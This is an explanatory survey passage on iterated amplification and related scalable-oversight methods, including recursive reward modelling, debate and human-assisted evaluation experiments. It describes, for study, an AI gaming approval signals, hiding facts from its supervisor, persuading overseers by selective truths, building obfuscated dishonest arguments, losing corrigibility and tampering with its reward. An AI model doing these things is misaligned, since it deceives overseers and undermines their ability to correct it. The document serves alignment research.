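Iterated amplification closely resembles Expert Iteration, a method for learning board games that *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied to Hex. An "apprentice", usually a neural network, chooses moves quickly, while an "expert" chooses them slowly by using tree search to explore many possible continuations of the game. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, and the expert then uses the improved apprentice to decide which continuations to explore.

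Anthony and colleagues measured the two halves of this cycle separately. After training on the moves of an ordinary tree search, the apprentice played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Search guided by the apprentice then beat the ordinary search in 97 per cent of games, whereas doubling the amount of ordinary search gave a win rate of only 56 per cent. In iterated amplification, imitation corresponds to the distillation step and guided search to the amplification step.

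AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, introduced, works in a similar way. Its network looks at a board position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the game's result, v. Training minimises

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted result with the actual result z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win. The middle term is small when the network's own move probabilities match π, the move probabilities produced by the search, so it does the same job as step 4 of iterated amplification. The last term discourages large parameters.

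Iterated amplification has no equivalent of z, the outcome of a game. The rules of chess determine who won, however badly both sides played, so a network that overrates its positions will lose games it predicted it would win. In iterated amplification, only Amplify^H(X) determines which transit design is better, so what counts as a good answer depends on how H splits the question and combines the answers. If H always forgets to ask about maintenance, X will learn to ignore maintenance, and no later result in training will reveal the mistake.

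Paul Christiano compared amplification to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). He described AlphaGo Zero as repeatedly applying an improvement step to a policy until the step no longer changes it. He thought the same procedure could produce a system that was both powerful and safe if someone found an improvement step that also preserved the system's good intentions. He did not think tree search would be such a step if it pursued a simple goal in the real world, but thought that letting a well-intentioned system "think longer" might be. In the post's comments, he agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the experiments.

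Success at Go does not show that amplification preserves good intentions. AlexMennen (2018) points out in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* that people usually measure a Go program on a single scale of ability and don't separately measure whether it is trying to do the right thing. But a transit adviser could become better at analysing networks while giving less weight to what passengers need.

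Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a related objection in an essay published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute. A large group of well-intentioned agents could carry out an advanced optimisation algorithm, with each agent doing one small step. If none of them understood the algorithm or what it was for, none could tell whether it served a good purpose. A system made of well-intentioned parts is therefore not always well-intentioned itself, so the safety of amplification has to rest on a narrower assumption.

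In Yudkowsky's example, every step could originate in human supervision without anyone having supervised the whole. This also counts against a common summary of the method, given in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), that the stronger system stays aligned because all its abilities and behaviour originate in human supervision.

Developers of current reasoning models also alternate between improving a model and distilling the result, but they usually have an external check. According to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), the developers of DeepSeek R1 and several other models repeatedly trained a model with reinforcement learning, collected its written reasoning, checked it against known solutions, and used it to give the original model a better start in the next round.

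*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) considers what happens when such checks become scarce. It argues that training loops need an independent source of evidence to tell real improvement from an increasingly persuasive imitation of it, and that no current method has shown safe, open-ended growth in ability.

### From answers to rewards

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in distillation, a student model can learn from its teacher's full outputs or from a numerical reward derived from the teacher, and that the teacher can be the student itself. In the essay series *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano presents iterated amplification as an outline in which developers can use different algorithms for amplification and for reward learning.

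To get a reward, developers ask the amplified supervisor a different kind of question. Instead of "Which transit design is better?", they ask "How good is this comparison of the two designs?" The procedure then has five steps:

1. X produces an answer or some other behaviour.
2. H judges it with help from copies of X. One copy might check the cost estimates, another might look for passengers whom the answer has overlooked, and H combines their findings into a score.
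3. A reward model learns to predict these scores.
4. Reinforcement learning trains X to produce behaviour with a high predicted score.
5. Copies of the improved X help H with the next round of judgements.

As in decoupled approval, the score has to cover long-term consequences, and X's training is myopic. Reinforcement learning is still useful because X writes its answer one word at a time. Each word counts as an action, but the reward comes only after the last one, so the training algorithm has to determine which words contributed to the score.

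H could also compare two answers instead of scoring each one. Separate scores are often inconsistent. For example, H might give 70 to one answer in the morning and 73 to a slightly worse one in the afternoon, which would train X to prefer the worse answer. The difference is easier to judge when H sees both at once. Two copies of X can then be trained against each other, each rewarded according to how much better H judges its answer to be than the other's. Once neither copy can gain by changing its answers, X should not give answers that H would consider clearly worse than an alternative X could find.

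*Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) uses an Atari game to describe a puzzle about how such a system would keep improving. Suppose the amplified supervisor rates moves and X learns to choose moves with high ratings. X gets better at playing, but this does not obviously make it better at helping H rate moves. If it doesn't, the ratings would stop improving, and the method would be no different from ordinary reinforcement learning.

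His solution is to train X on the questions that H asks while rating. To rate a move, H might ask a copy of X for the most useful information about the move's consequences. The amplified supervisor can score that reply for usefulness, and X can learn to give more useful replies. This improves H's ratings and the training signal for choosing moves.

### What X can exploit

The difference between imitation and reward shows up in the formulas for updating X. Let p_θ(A | Q) be the probability that X gives answer A to question Q. Imitation uses

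θ ← θ + α · ∇_θ log p_θ(A* | Q)

where A* is the answer that Amplify^H(X) gave. Reward maximisation uses

θ ← θ + α · s(Q, A) · ∇_θ log p_θ(A | Q)

where A is an answer from X, and s(Q, A) is the score it received. This is the coupled form of the policy-gradient update in the previous section.

Under imitation, X becomes more likely to repeat the answer that the combined system chooses. X gains nothing from persuasive writing, because nobody rates what it writes. Under reward maximisation, X chooses the answer, and training reinforces anything that raises the score, whether a better analysis or a more flattering tone. Decoupling does not help with this, because the query itself misleads the supervisor.

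In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) calls the two versions imitative and approval-based amplification, and compares what each would produce with unlimited data, model size and training time. Imitative amplification would produce HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of people who consult one another. Its safety would depend on the people and their instructions. Developers have some control over both, but people in the tree could still pursue a bad policy by accident or on purpose.

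In approval-based amplification, the tree also contains models, each optimizing for the approval of the people and models below it. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that such a tree is safe, since any of the models might game the approval signal. This training also directly rewards X for fooling H, which could make X more likely to hide facts when H inspects it.

People can often recognise a good idea they would not have had themselves, so approval-based amplification can reward X for an argument that no person would have thought of. With imitation, X can learn only what H and the copies would have said. Approval may also provide more information for training than a simple measure of how far two answers differ.

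Hubinger points out that X could also find ideas that sound convincing but are bad. Developers will notice if these ideas fail quickly, but approval-based amplification may look better than it is if they take a long time to fail, like a transit plan that impresses every reviewer and fails after ten years.

Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* describes a different weakness of imitation. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. If training rewards the robot only for doing exactly what the person does, its best policy is to knock the pile over every time. That matches the person in 5 per cent of cases, whereas stacking the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person would prefer, never matches because the person never does it.

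The same could happen in amplification if H and the copies worked out answers too complex for a single copy to reproduce. X might learn to imitate the confident opening of an expert analysis without being able to complete it. Rewarding X for useful answers could instead lead it to give a simpler, correct answer. *Against mimicry* concludes that falling back on maximisation is sensible and is the only response to the problem that researchers really understand. It adds that trying to fix imitation is still worthwhile, because maximisation has problems of its own.

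The imitator X also assists H, so its answers influence what H says next, which X then has to predict. Hubinger notes that a model optimizing for the accuracy of its later predictions could give H simpler and less useful answers to make H easier to predict. Myopic training is meant to prevent this.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that a very capable system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one is wrong. In iterated amplification, the system imitates a person who relies on copies of the system, so applying their conclusion to it would also require showing that the copies don't introduce new dangers.

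Reward maximisation also gives rare mistakes by the supervisor more influence. Suppose one answer in a million fools the supervisor into giving a very high score. A person who reads a hundred answers probably won't see one, but a training run that samples ten million will produce about ten. After each one, the update makes X more likely to give that answer, so X gets rewarded for it more often. Wei Dai raised this concern in a comment on William_S's post and suggested quantilisation as a possible remedy, in which X would choose at random among good answers instead of seeking the highest score.

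William_S replied that imitation has the same problem if H is free to search. H could have the copies write thousands of answers, rate them all and return the one with the highest rating. If that answer had fooled the raters, X would learn to imitate it. Developers could tell H to search less, but they would have to work out how much is safe and whether the system would still be useful.

Developers can also combine the two methods. Hubinger describes training X to imitate the amplified supervisor while also rewarding it for answers that help the supervisor succeed at some other task. Developers could use the reward to speed up early learning, then reduce its weight until only imitation remained. Or they could keep the reward but limit how far X may depart from imitation. The first option should lead to the same result as imitation alone if the rewarded task teaches X something useful for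 imitating the supervisor. The safety of the second depends on how developers measure the departure, because a small change in an answer's wording can greatly change what it leads people to do.

If developers do maximise reward, the supervisor has to become harder to fool as training continues. William_S hoped that H could use more copies of X to check each new answer as the number of samples grew, so that no misleading answer would get through. This assumes that enough checking would expose any misleading answer. He also suggested that the supervisor could reject anything doubtful, though this would mean losing many good answers. He thought both ideas still needed to be worked out.

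## Do decomposition and model assistance improve human judgement?

People with help from a model usually find mistakes they would have missed alone, but it is harder to show that they judge better than the model would without them. Iterated amplification, which trains a model on the verdicts of a person who consults copies of it, needs both. The copies are only worth consulting if they improve the person's judgement, and the model has something to learn only if the person and the copies together judge better than one copy.

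The second condition gets harder to meet as models improve. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Amplification is meant for tasks where models will eventually be better than people.

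### Splitting an argument among judges

Decomposition works only if people who each see a small part of a problem can together reach a good answer. The research organisation Ought (2020), which called this idea "factored cognition", tested it on film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then wrote subclaims to support it and backed each one with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument.

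Each judge saw only one step, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Ought combined the estimates of at least four judges per step and accepted the main claim only if every step passed. Of the 51 arguments, 49 had enough judgements at full length.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
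| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass mark for each row after seeing the results. Under a more ordinary rule, accuracy on the full arguments fell to 59 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim, and 40 per cent of the accepted claims were false. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not say whether the full arguments really worked better than the shorter ones.

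When judges accepted a false claim, it was usually because they overlooked missing evidence or because a single step was still too complicated. One such claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the activists "kids" and "brats". Details scattered through the review made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation could show this.

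Some true claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer might convey over two paragraphs that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. Requiring every step to pass can also cause sound arguments to fail. If judges accepted each valid step 80 per cent of the time, a four-step argument would pass 41 per cent of the time.

### Training on judgements of parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used decomposition to train a model on a realistic task, summarising novels. A program cut a novel into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, the model summarised each group, and the process repeated until one summary covered the book.

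People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries. A reward model was trained on the comparisons, and GPT-3 was trained with reinforcement learning on each summary separately. The judges assessed each summary only against the text the model had received, which at later stages was a set of earlier summaries, so they never had to read the whole book. Collecting judgements of whole-book summaries directly would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

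To test the result, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than human-written ones, and they often read like a list of events.

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single stage, because they accumulated mistakes from every stage. If an early summary misreports a scene, a later one can faithfully repeat the mistake and still earn a good rating. Training on every stage worked no better than training only on the first group of passages and their joint summary, although it should have helped. The last model that Wu and colleagues trained on every stage was noticeably worse than the one before.

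Splitting the book caused some of the mistakes. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model had only that passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also point out that a growing resentment might appear in small details throughout a novel, each too minor to be included in a chapter summary.

The experiment shows that people can train a model on a long task by judging its work on smaller parts of the task. It tests only part of iterated amplification, because a fixed program split the task and nobody distilled the process into a model that could summarise a book in one pass.

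### Critiques for human evaluators

A model can also help by pointing out possible flaws and leaving the judgement to a person. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to criticise summaries. They asked people to find as many flaws as they could, with or without eight critiques from the model. People with the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws and took little extra time.

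People might have just accepted the model's suggestions, so Saunders and colleagues also used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. Assisted readers found the flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for unassisted readers. The writers judged 71 per cent of assisted criticisms valid, compared with 73 per cent of unassisted ones, so the assisted criticisms were almost as accurate.

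The critiques helped less when people had to choose the better of two answers, the kind of judgement that usually trains a reward model. Critiques by the model improved their accuracy only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Critiques by other people improved it significantly, which suggests that the quality of the model's critiques was the limiting factor.

Saunders and colleagues also found that a model may detect a flaw it cannot explain. On the summaries, the model's own score for whether an answer was flawed was a better guide to good answers than its written critiques, even when a person judged the critiques. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. An assistant like this could score an answer as flawed without making the supervisor aware of the problem.

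Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described them, so the experimenters knew which bugs a review should find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the same code, spending around 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

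CriticGPT also reported many bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited its reviews produced more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, so the contractors improved on the model mainly by removing false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a critic on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison overstates the benefit to judgement, because the first figure covers only answers that the critic had flagged.

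Neither experiment tested whether assistance leads to a better-trained model. McAleese and colleagues considered such a test too expensive. They also warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own, in which case training might suffer even if people caught more bugs.

### When does the person add anything?

Recchia and colleagues tested people in a situation closer to the one amplification would create. Their participants lacked specialist knowledge, saw the actual answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and knew that the model was usually but not always right.

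In the first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the model, which had answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. The model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so a loss of 5 percentage points on the questions it got right would, for example, cancel a gain of 15 points on those it got wrong.

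In the second study, participants researched the model's long answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The guidance gave no overall benefit.

These results are less encouraging than those of an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who talked to a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This fits a simple strategy in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise copy the model's.

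That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if neither checks the other's answers. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30 per cent of the questions, and the model gets 75 per cent right, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. Together they score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75, or 82.5 per cent. But the person adds nothing once the model correctly answers every question the person can. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models become more capable.

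Evidence is mixed on how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, a model argued for an answer that was right only half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, so their accuracy fell. In the 2022 study, however, larger models wrote summaries whose flaws were harder to find, but their ability to criticise those summaries improved faster. Results on artificial tasks were less clear, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect the trend to continue.

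A stronger assistant is therefore more useful if it helps the judge find errors, and more dangerous if it argues for a wrong answer. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reported illegal online content and had to identify the relevant legal provision. "Evaluative AI", which presents evidence about possible answers instead of just recommending one, made them substantially more accurate when the AI was wrong. It helped less with errors that were completely out of scope, which people already handled much better than near misses.

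Noticing an error in a model's output may not be enough to improve human judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI judge of teaching videos. Experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct output. They revised their own ratings 21 per cent of the time when the output contained a planted error and 17 per cent when it was correct, so their doubts had little effect on the ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn little from the experts' doubts.

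Developers could also ask people to judge only the cases where they are most likely to help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked the factual accuracy of 611 examples on which the AI's confidence was 75 per cent or lower. The best cut-off depends on how good the assistance is, because people should take on more cases if help improves their judgement. However, they would never see mistakes the AI made with confidence above the cut-off.

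### How errors grow

Even accurate subanswers may not be accurate enough. Suppose, as in the permutation task, that each answer needs two correct subanswers and errors are independent. If the answers at the bottom have accuracy p, then the accuracy after d levels of combination is

p^(2^d)

With five levels, all 32 answers have to be right, so at p = 0.99 accuracy falls to 72.5 per cent. This assumes that the person combines the subanswers perfectly. The last column gives the accuracy if 1 per cent of the combinations also go wrong.

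| Levels of combination | Answers needed from the bottom | Accuracy with perfect combination | Accuracy if 1% of combinations fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| 3 | 8 | 92.3% | 86.0% |
| 4 | 16 | 85.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 72.5% | 53.1% |

Small errors may matter less in real questions than in mathematical proofs, where one wrong step invalidates the whole argument. For example, a small mistake in the estimated cost of a tunnel won't necessarily change which transit design is better.

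Checking helps in proportion to the errors it catches. If someone checked the 32 bottom-level answers and corrected half of the wrong ones, accuracy after five levels would rise from 72.5 to 85 per cent.

Redundancy can help much more, but only if mistakes are independent. If three copies answer each bottom question and the majority wins, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³, or about 0.03 per cent, and the accuracy after five levels would be 99 per cent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all three copies shared nine-tenths of the errors, voting would raise the accuracy only to about 75 per cent.

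When several people rely on the same assistant, their judgements can stop being independent. In a feasibility study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a conference submission and then rated the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings cannot show whether the critique corrected the original reviewers' errors or anchored the four raters to its assessment. If it anchored them, averaging their ratings would be little better than using one.

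### Flaws that nobody can find

Checking also assumes that someone can find the mistakes. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described arguments for which this assumption fails. They were studying debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, but they used people in place of the AI systems. A dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could say only that any given step had a small chance of being wrong.

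Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X either. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range into smaller pieces, almost all of which contain no factor.

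Checking steps at random is unlikely to help the judge. If an argument has a million steps and one is false, checking a thousand gives a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical, because in both cases the author claims that every step is right and the opponent claims that there must be an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and testing for primes is easy. But they found they could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying. The debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the conclusion were true, and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. After enough of these, some are almost certainly false, and the debater can use them to support the wrong conclusion. Honest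 arguments about the same questions were also long, and a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

The problem affects amplification because H cannot inspect the whole tree of subquestions and relies on the copies to identify which parts need attention. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a supervisor can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to hold despite a few. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. For those decisions, developers would have to trust what a model has learned from data without checking its reasoning in each case.

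Long arguments are hard to avoid because an AI system and a person may need very different explanations. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation can be short for an AI system but far too long to write out in steps a person can judge. Debate protocols are therefore designed to explore only a small part of this written-out version. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, a dishonest debater can then easily use obfuscation to create a hard problem for an honest one.

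A later proposal, prover-estimator debate, removes the need to locate the flaw. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover must then show that some of these probabilities are wrong. If neither system knows where the flaw is, the estimator can spread its doubt across all the subclaims. The method's guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion.

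Researchers disagree about how much this solves. The protocol is designed to stop false claims from winning through obfuscation, but some true claims may have no stable argument, so the judge would still have no good reason to accept them. A proof about ideal debaters also doesn't show that the protocol works with trained models and human judges.

### Missing evidence and missing ability

A supervisor may give a wrong rating because she cannot see what happened or because she cannot understand it. A second camera could have shown that the robot hand was not holding the ball, but more evidence would not help someone who cannot follow a difficult proof. Decomposition and critiques mainly help supervisors who cannot understand what they see. Splitting a task can worsen a lack of evidence, as it did for Ought's judges and for the model that read one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*.

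When a supervisor lacks evidence, developers can try to infer what she believed and interpret her rating accordingly. Lang and colleagues (2024) represented her belief as a probability for each thing that might have happened, and showed in toy examples that modelling this belief can help a system learn from partial observations.

Suppose a robot can clean a room or shut the door on the mess, and the supervisor sees only a closed door. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the room is clean. If a clean room is worth 10 to her and a dirty one is worth 0, she gives 8 in both cases, so the robot has no reason to clean. But developers who know her belief can write the rating as

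8 = 0.8 · V(clean) + 0.2 · V(dirty)

One more rating with the door open, in which she sees a clean room and gives it 10, shows that V(dirty) is 0. If the developers also have a record of what the robot did, they can reward it correctly when the door is shut.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, think it unrealistic that people hold probabilities for whole sequences of events. They assume that people think in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Let λ(ξ) be a list of how strongly each feature is present in some behaviour ξ, and let ε(o) be a list of how strongly the supervisor believes each one is present after an observation o. If R lists the value she places on each feature, then the true value and her rating are

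G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) · Rᵢ

G_O(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) · Rᵢ

Ordinary reward learning treats the rating as the true value. Lang and Forré use the second equation to infer R, then substitute it into the first. Take two features, "ball grasped" and "hand in front of the ball". If every image makes the supervisor believe that the hand grasped the ball, her ratings reveal the value of grasping but not of blocking the view. Her rating of an image from the side, which she interprets correctly, supplies the missing value. In general, the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs across all observations can be combined to produce every combination of features that can occur.

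The same equations apply to a supervisor who sees everything but misunderstands it. Her ε might represent a faulty proof as correct, and developers who knew this could discount her approval. But they would also need λ, which represents whether the proof is actually correct, and she was unable to judge that. If she lacked only evidence, λ might come from a log or sensor she didn't see, but when she lacks the ability to judge, it has to come from something that understands the behaviour better than she does.

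Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models might provide it. A model's internal features can differ from the supervisor's as long as a linear translation connects them in a way that fits her beliefs. The paper is theoretical and the proposal is preliminary. It would make the reward depend on what another model represents, so developers would need some way to check that model.

### Does alignment survive from round to round?

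Accurate judgements in one round of amplification do not guarantee that A[n], the model after n rounds of amplification and distillation, will be safe when n is large. Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers behind the counterfactual oracle, raises this objection in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*.

Armstrong argues that alignment depends on what a system has to do and what it is able to do. A spam filter, for example, may be perfectly safe as long as it cannot influence who sends messages. This is an objection to the inductive argument that if A[0] is aligned with what people want, and each round preserves alignment, then every later model is aligned too. Showing that A[n+1] is safe on the old tasks with the old options does not show that it is safe on the harder tasks with new options that it is being trained for.

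Small parts of a task can also be hard to do safely without knowing the whole. In Armstrong's example, a system driving someone to an important meeting must decide whether it may run over a pigeon, and the answer could depend on whether the pigeon is common or the last of its species. Giving every copy the full context would undermine the idea that each can do its small job safely while only H considers the whole task.

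He also describes how manipulation could develop without anyone intending it. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then favours whatever gets H to accept a plan fastest. After several rounds, the copies could be very good at persuading H, who would have to rely on the same copies to discover this. They could persuade H without lying, by selecting which true facts to present.

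According to a comment on the post, Christiano's answer is that each model has to be corrigible, meaning that it tries to help the user and keep the user in control, but the rounds do not have to preserve a complete set of human values. The first model would learn this attitude from H, and later ones would keep it. A system that pursued slightly wrong values would have a reason to resist correction, but a corrigible system with a slightly wrong idea of what the user wants should still accept it, so its mistakes need not accumulate.

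Whether corrigibility lasts depends largely on whether errors are corrected faster than they arise. If each round had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing corrigibility for good, the chance of keeping it through 50 rounds would be about 61 per cent. If later rounds could repair small losses, that chance could be much higher. The comment includes the caveats that learning corrigibility may be as difficult as learning values, and that the plan fails if H doesn't want to keep the user in control. Armstrong remained doubtful because his own attempts to make a strong form of corrigibility work had repeatedly failed.

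The experiments with people do not settle the dispute, because they measure accuracy, not whether a model keeps its user in control. The critic models also cover only the first step of a repeated process. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know when a second step would be appropriate, or whether critiques would work well in that step.

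## Why do many reward-learning proposals depend on these methods?

Many reward-learning proposals depend on amplification or decoupled feedback because they need judgements that are both competent and free from the agent's influence. When Everitt and colleagues noted this dependence in 2021, they listed six earlier works but didn't say which method each relies on. At least three of the six clearly rely on one of the methods. Recursive reward modelling needs amplification, and ReQueST and decoupled approval need hypothetical or decoupled feedback. Other proposals avoid both methods but need strong assumptions about the supervisor or about what designers can specify.

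### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues build on ordinary reward modelling. They assume that a system can learn its user's intentions accurately enough, and that evaluating a result is often easier than producing it. For example, known methods can take exponential time to find a round trip that visits every stop in a network exactly once, but anyone can check a proposed trip by reading down the list of stops.

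The second assumption fails for some yes-or-no questions. For example, a planner who doesn't know whether a tunnel will flood can't tell whether "no" is correct. Leike and colleagues argue that the assumption holds again if she asks for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to check than to devise. Obfuscated arguments are an exception because nobody can locate their flaws.

Some outcomes are too hard for a user to evaluate alone. Recursive reward modelling deals with these by training a series of agents:

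1. The user trains agent A₁ on a task simple enough to judge without help.
2. A₁ helps the user evaluate the work of A₂, which is learning a harder task. A reward model learns from these assisted judgements, and A₂ trains on its scores.
3. A₂ helps the user evaluate A₃, and so on.

Suppose A₂ is learning to write fantasy novels. Reading and assessing every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and comment on the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the novel, and the user can train an agent for it using ordinary reward modelling. Wu and colleagues trained a model to do a similar job, summarising books.

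Leike and colleagues describe their method as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. The agents can be separate models or copies of one model. In the imitation version an expert has to demonstrate reasoning, but here the user only has to judge outcomes.

The method also differs from approval-based amplification because the agent is not myopic. The user judges the outcome, and reinforcement learning assigns credit to the earlier actions that led to it. Hubinger points out that such an agent can learn long-term strategies that short-term approval would not reward. He thinks this makes the agent more capable but also more dangerous. For instance, if the models in the chain each preferred a different final result, they might compete for control over it.

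Leike and colleagues use an analogy from logic to suggest how far the method could extend. Ordinary reward modelling resembles solving a formula of the form

∃x φ(x)

which means "there is an x for which φ is true". The agent proposes a transit plan x, and the user checks whether it is good. With one assistant, the formula becomes

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

or "there is an x for which φ is true whatever y is". Here y could be an objection to the plan. The user only has to judge the plan against the objection that the assistant raises, because a plan that survives the strongest objection survives them all. Each further agent adds another ∃ or ∀, and a finite number of these is enough to express almost any formal statement that mathematicians care about. But the analogy assumes that every agent does its job perfectly. If the assistant misses the fatal objection, the user approves a bad plan with more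 confidence than before.

The user also has to split the evaluation into parts that cover everything important. If nobody assesses maintenance, A₂ may sacrifice it for a small gain elsewhere. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to split the evaluation and another look for what it leaves out. They do not know whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next. If developers could keep errors from growing, they could argue by induction that the whole series is aligned. Armstrong's objection that a harder task can make an aligned system unsafe would still apply to each step of that argument.

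Leike and colleagues treat tampering as a separate problem. They suggest feedback on hypotheticals as one way to rule out bad outcomes in advance, and planning with the current reward model as a way to deal with tampering.

### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two competing systems help the judge. As Leike and colleagues describe it, two copies of a model take turns making short statements about a question until they reach a fixed limit. A person then reads the transcript and picks the copy that made the most true and useful statements. The model trains by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does.

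The central assumption of debate is that telling the truth is easier than lying, because an opponent can expose a lie. In the first experiments, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debaters improved its accuracy. Leike and colleagues question whether the assumption holds for claims that are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters much more persuasive than themselves.

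Hubinger describes a version with cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of its opponent and the judge sees the answers. In theory, strong enough debaters could then convince a time-limited judge of the right answer to a very wide range of problems. Hubinger cautions that no real model is arbitrarily strong, and that some positions may be harder to defend than others, whether or not they are true. Arguments with many parts, for example, may be harder to defend.

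Debate does not require amplification, because the opponent helps the judge as an assistant would. It also uses coupled feedback, since the judge's verdict is used to reward the statements she has just read. The opponent can point out a misleading statement but cannot restore a verdict that a debater alters after the judge gives it.

### Planning with the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues (2021) assume that designers have a good way to train a reward function, and study how to remove the agent's motive to tamper with it. In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. On two other squares, the agent can itself change the reward values of rocks and diamonds.

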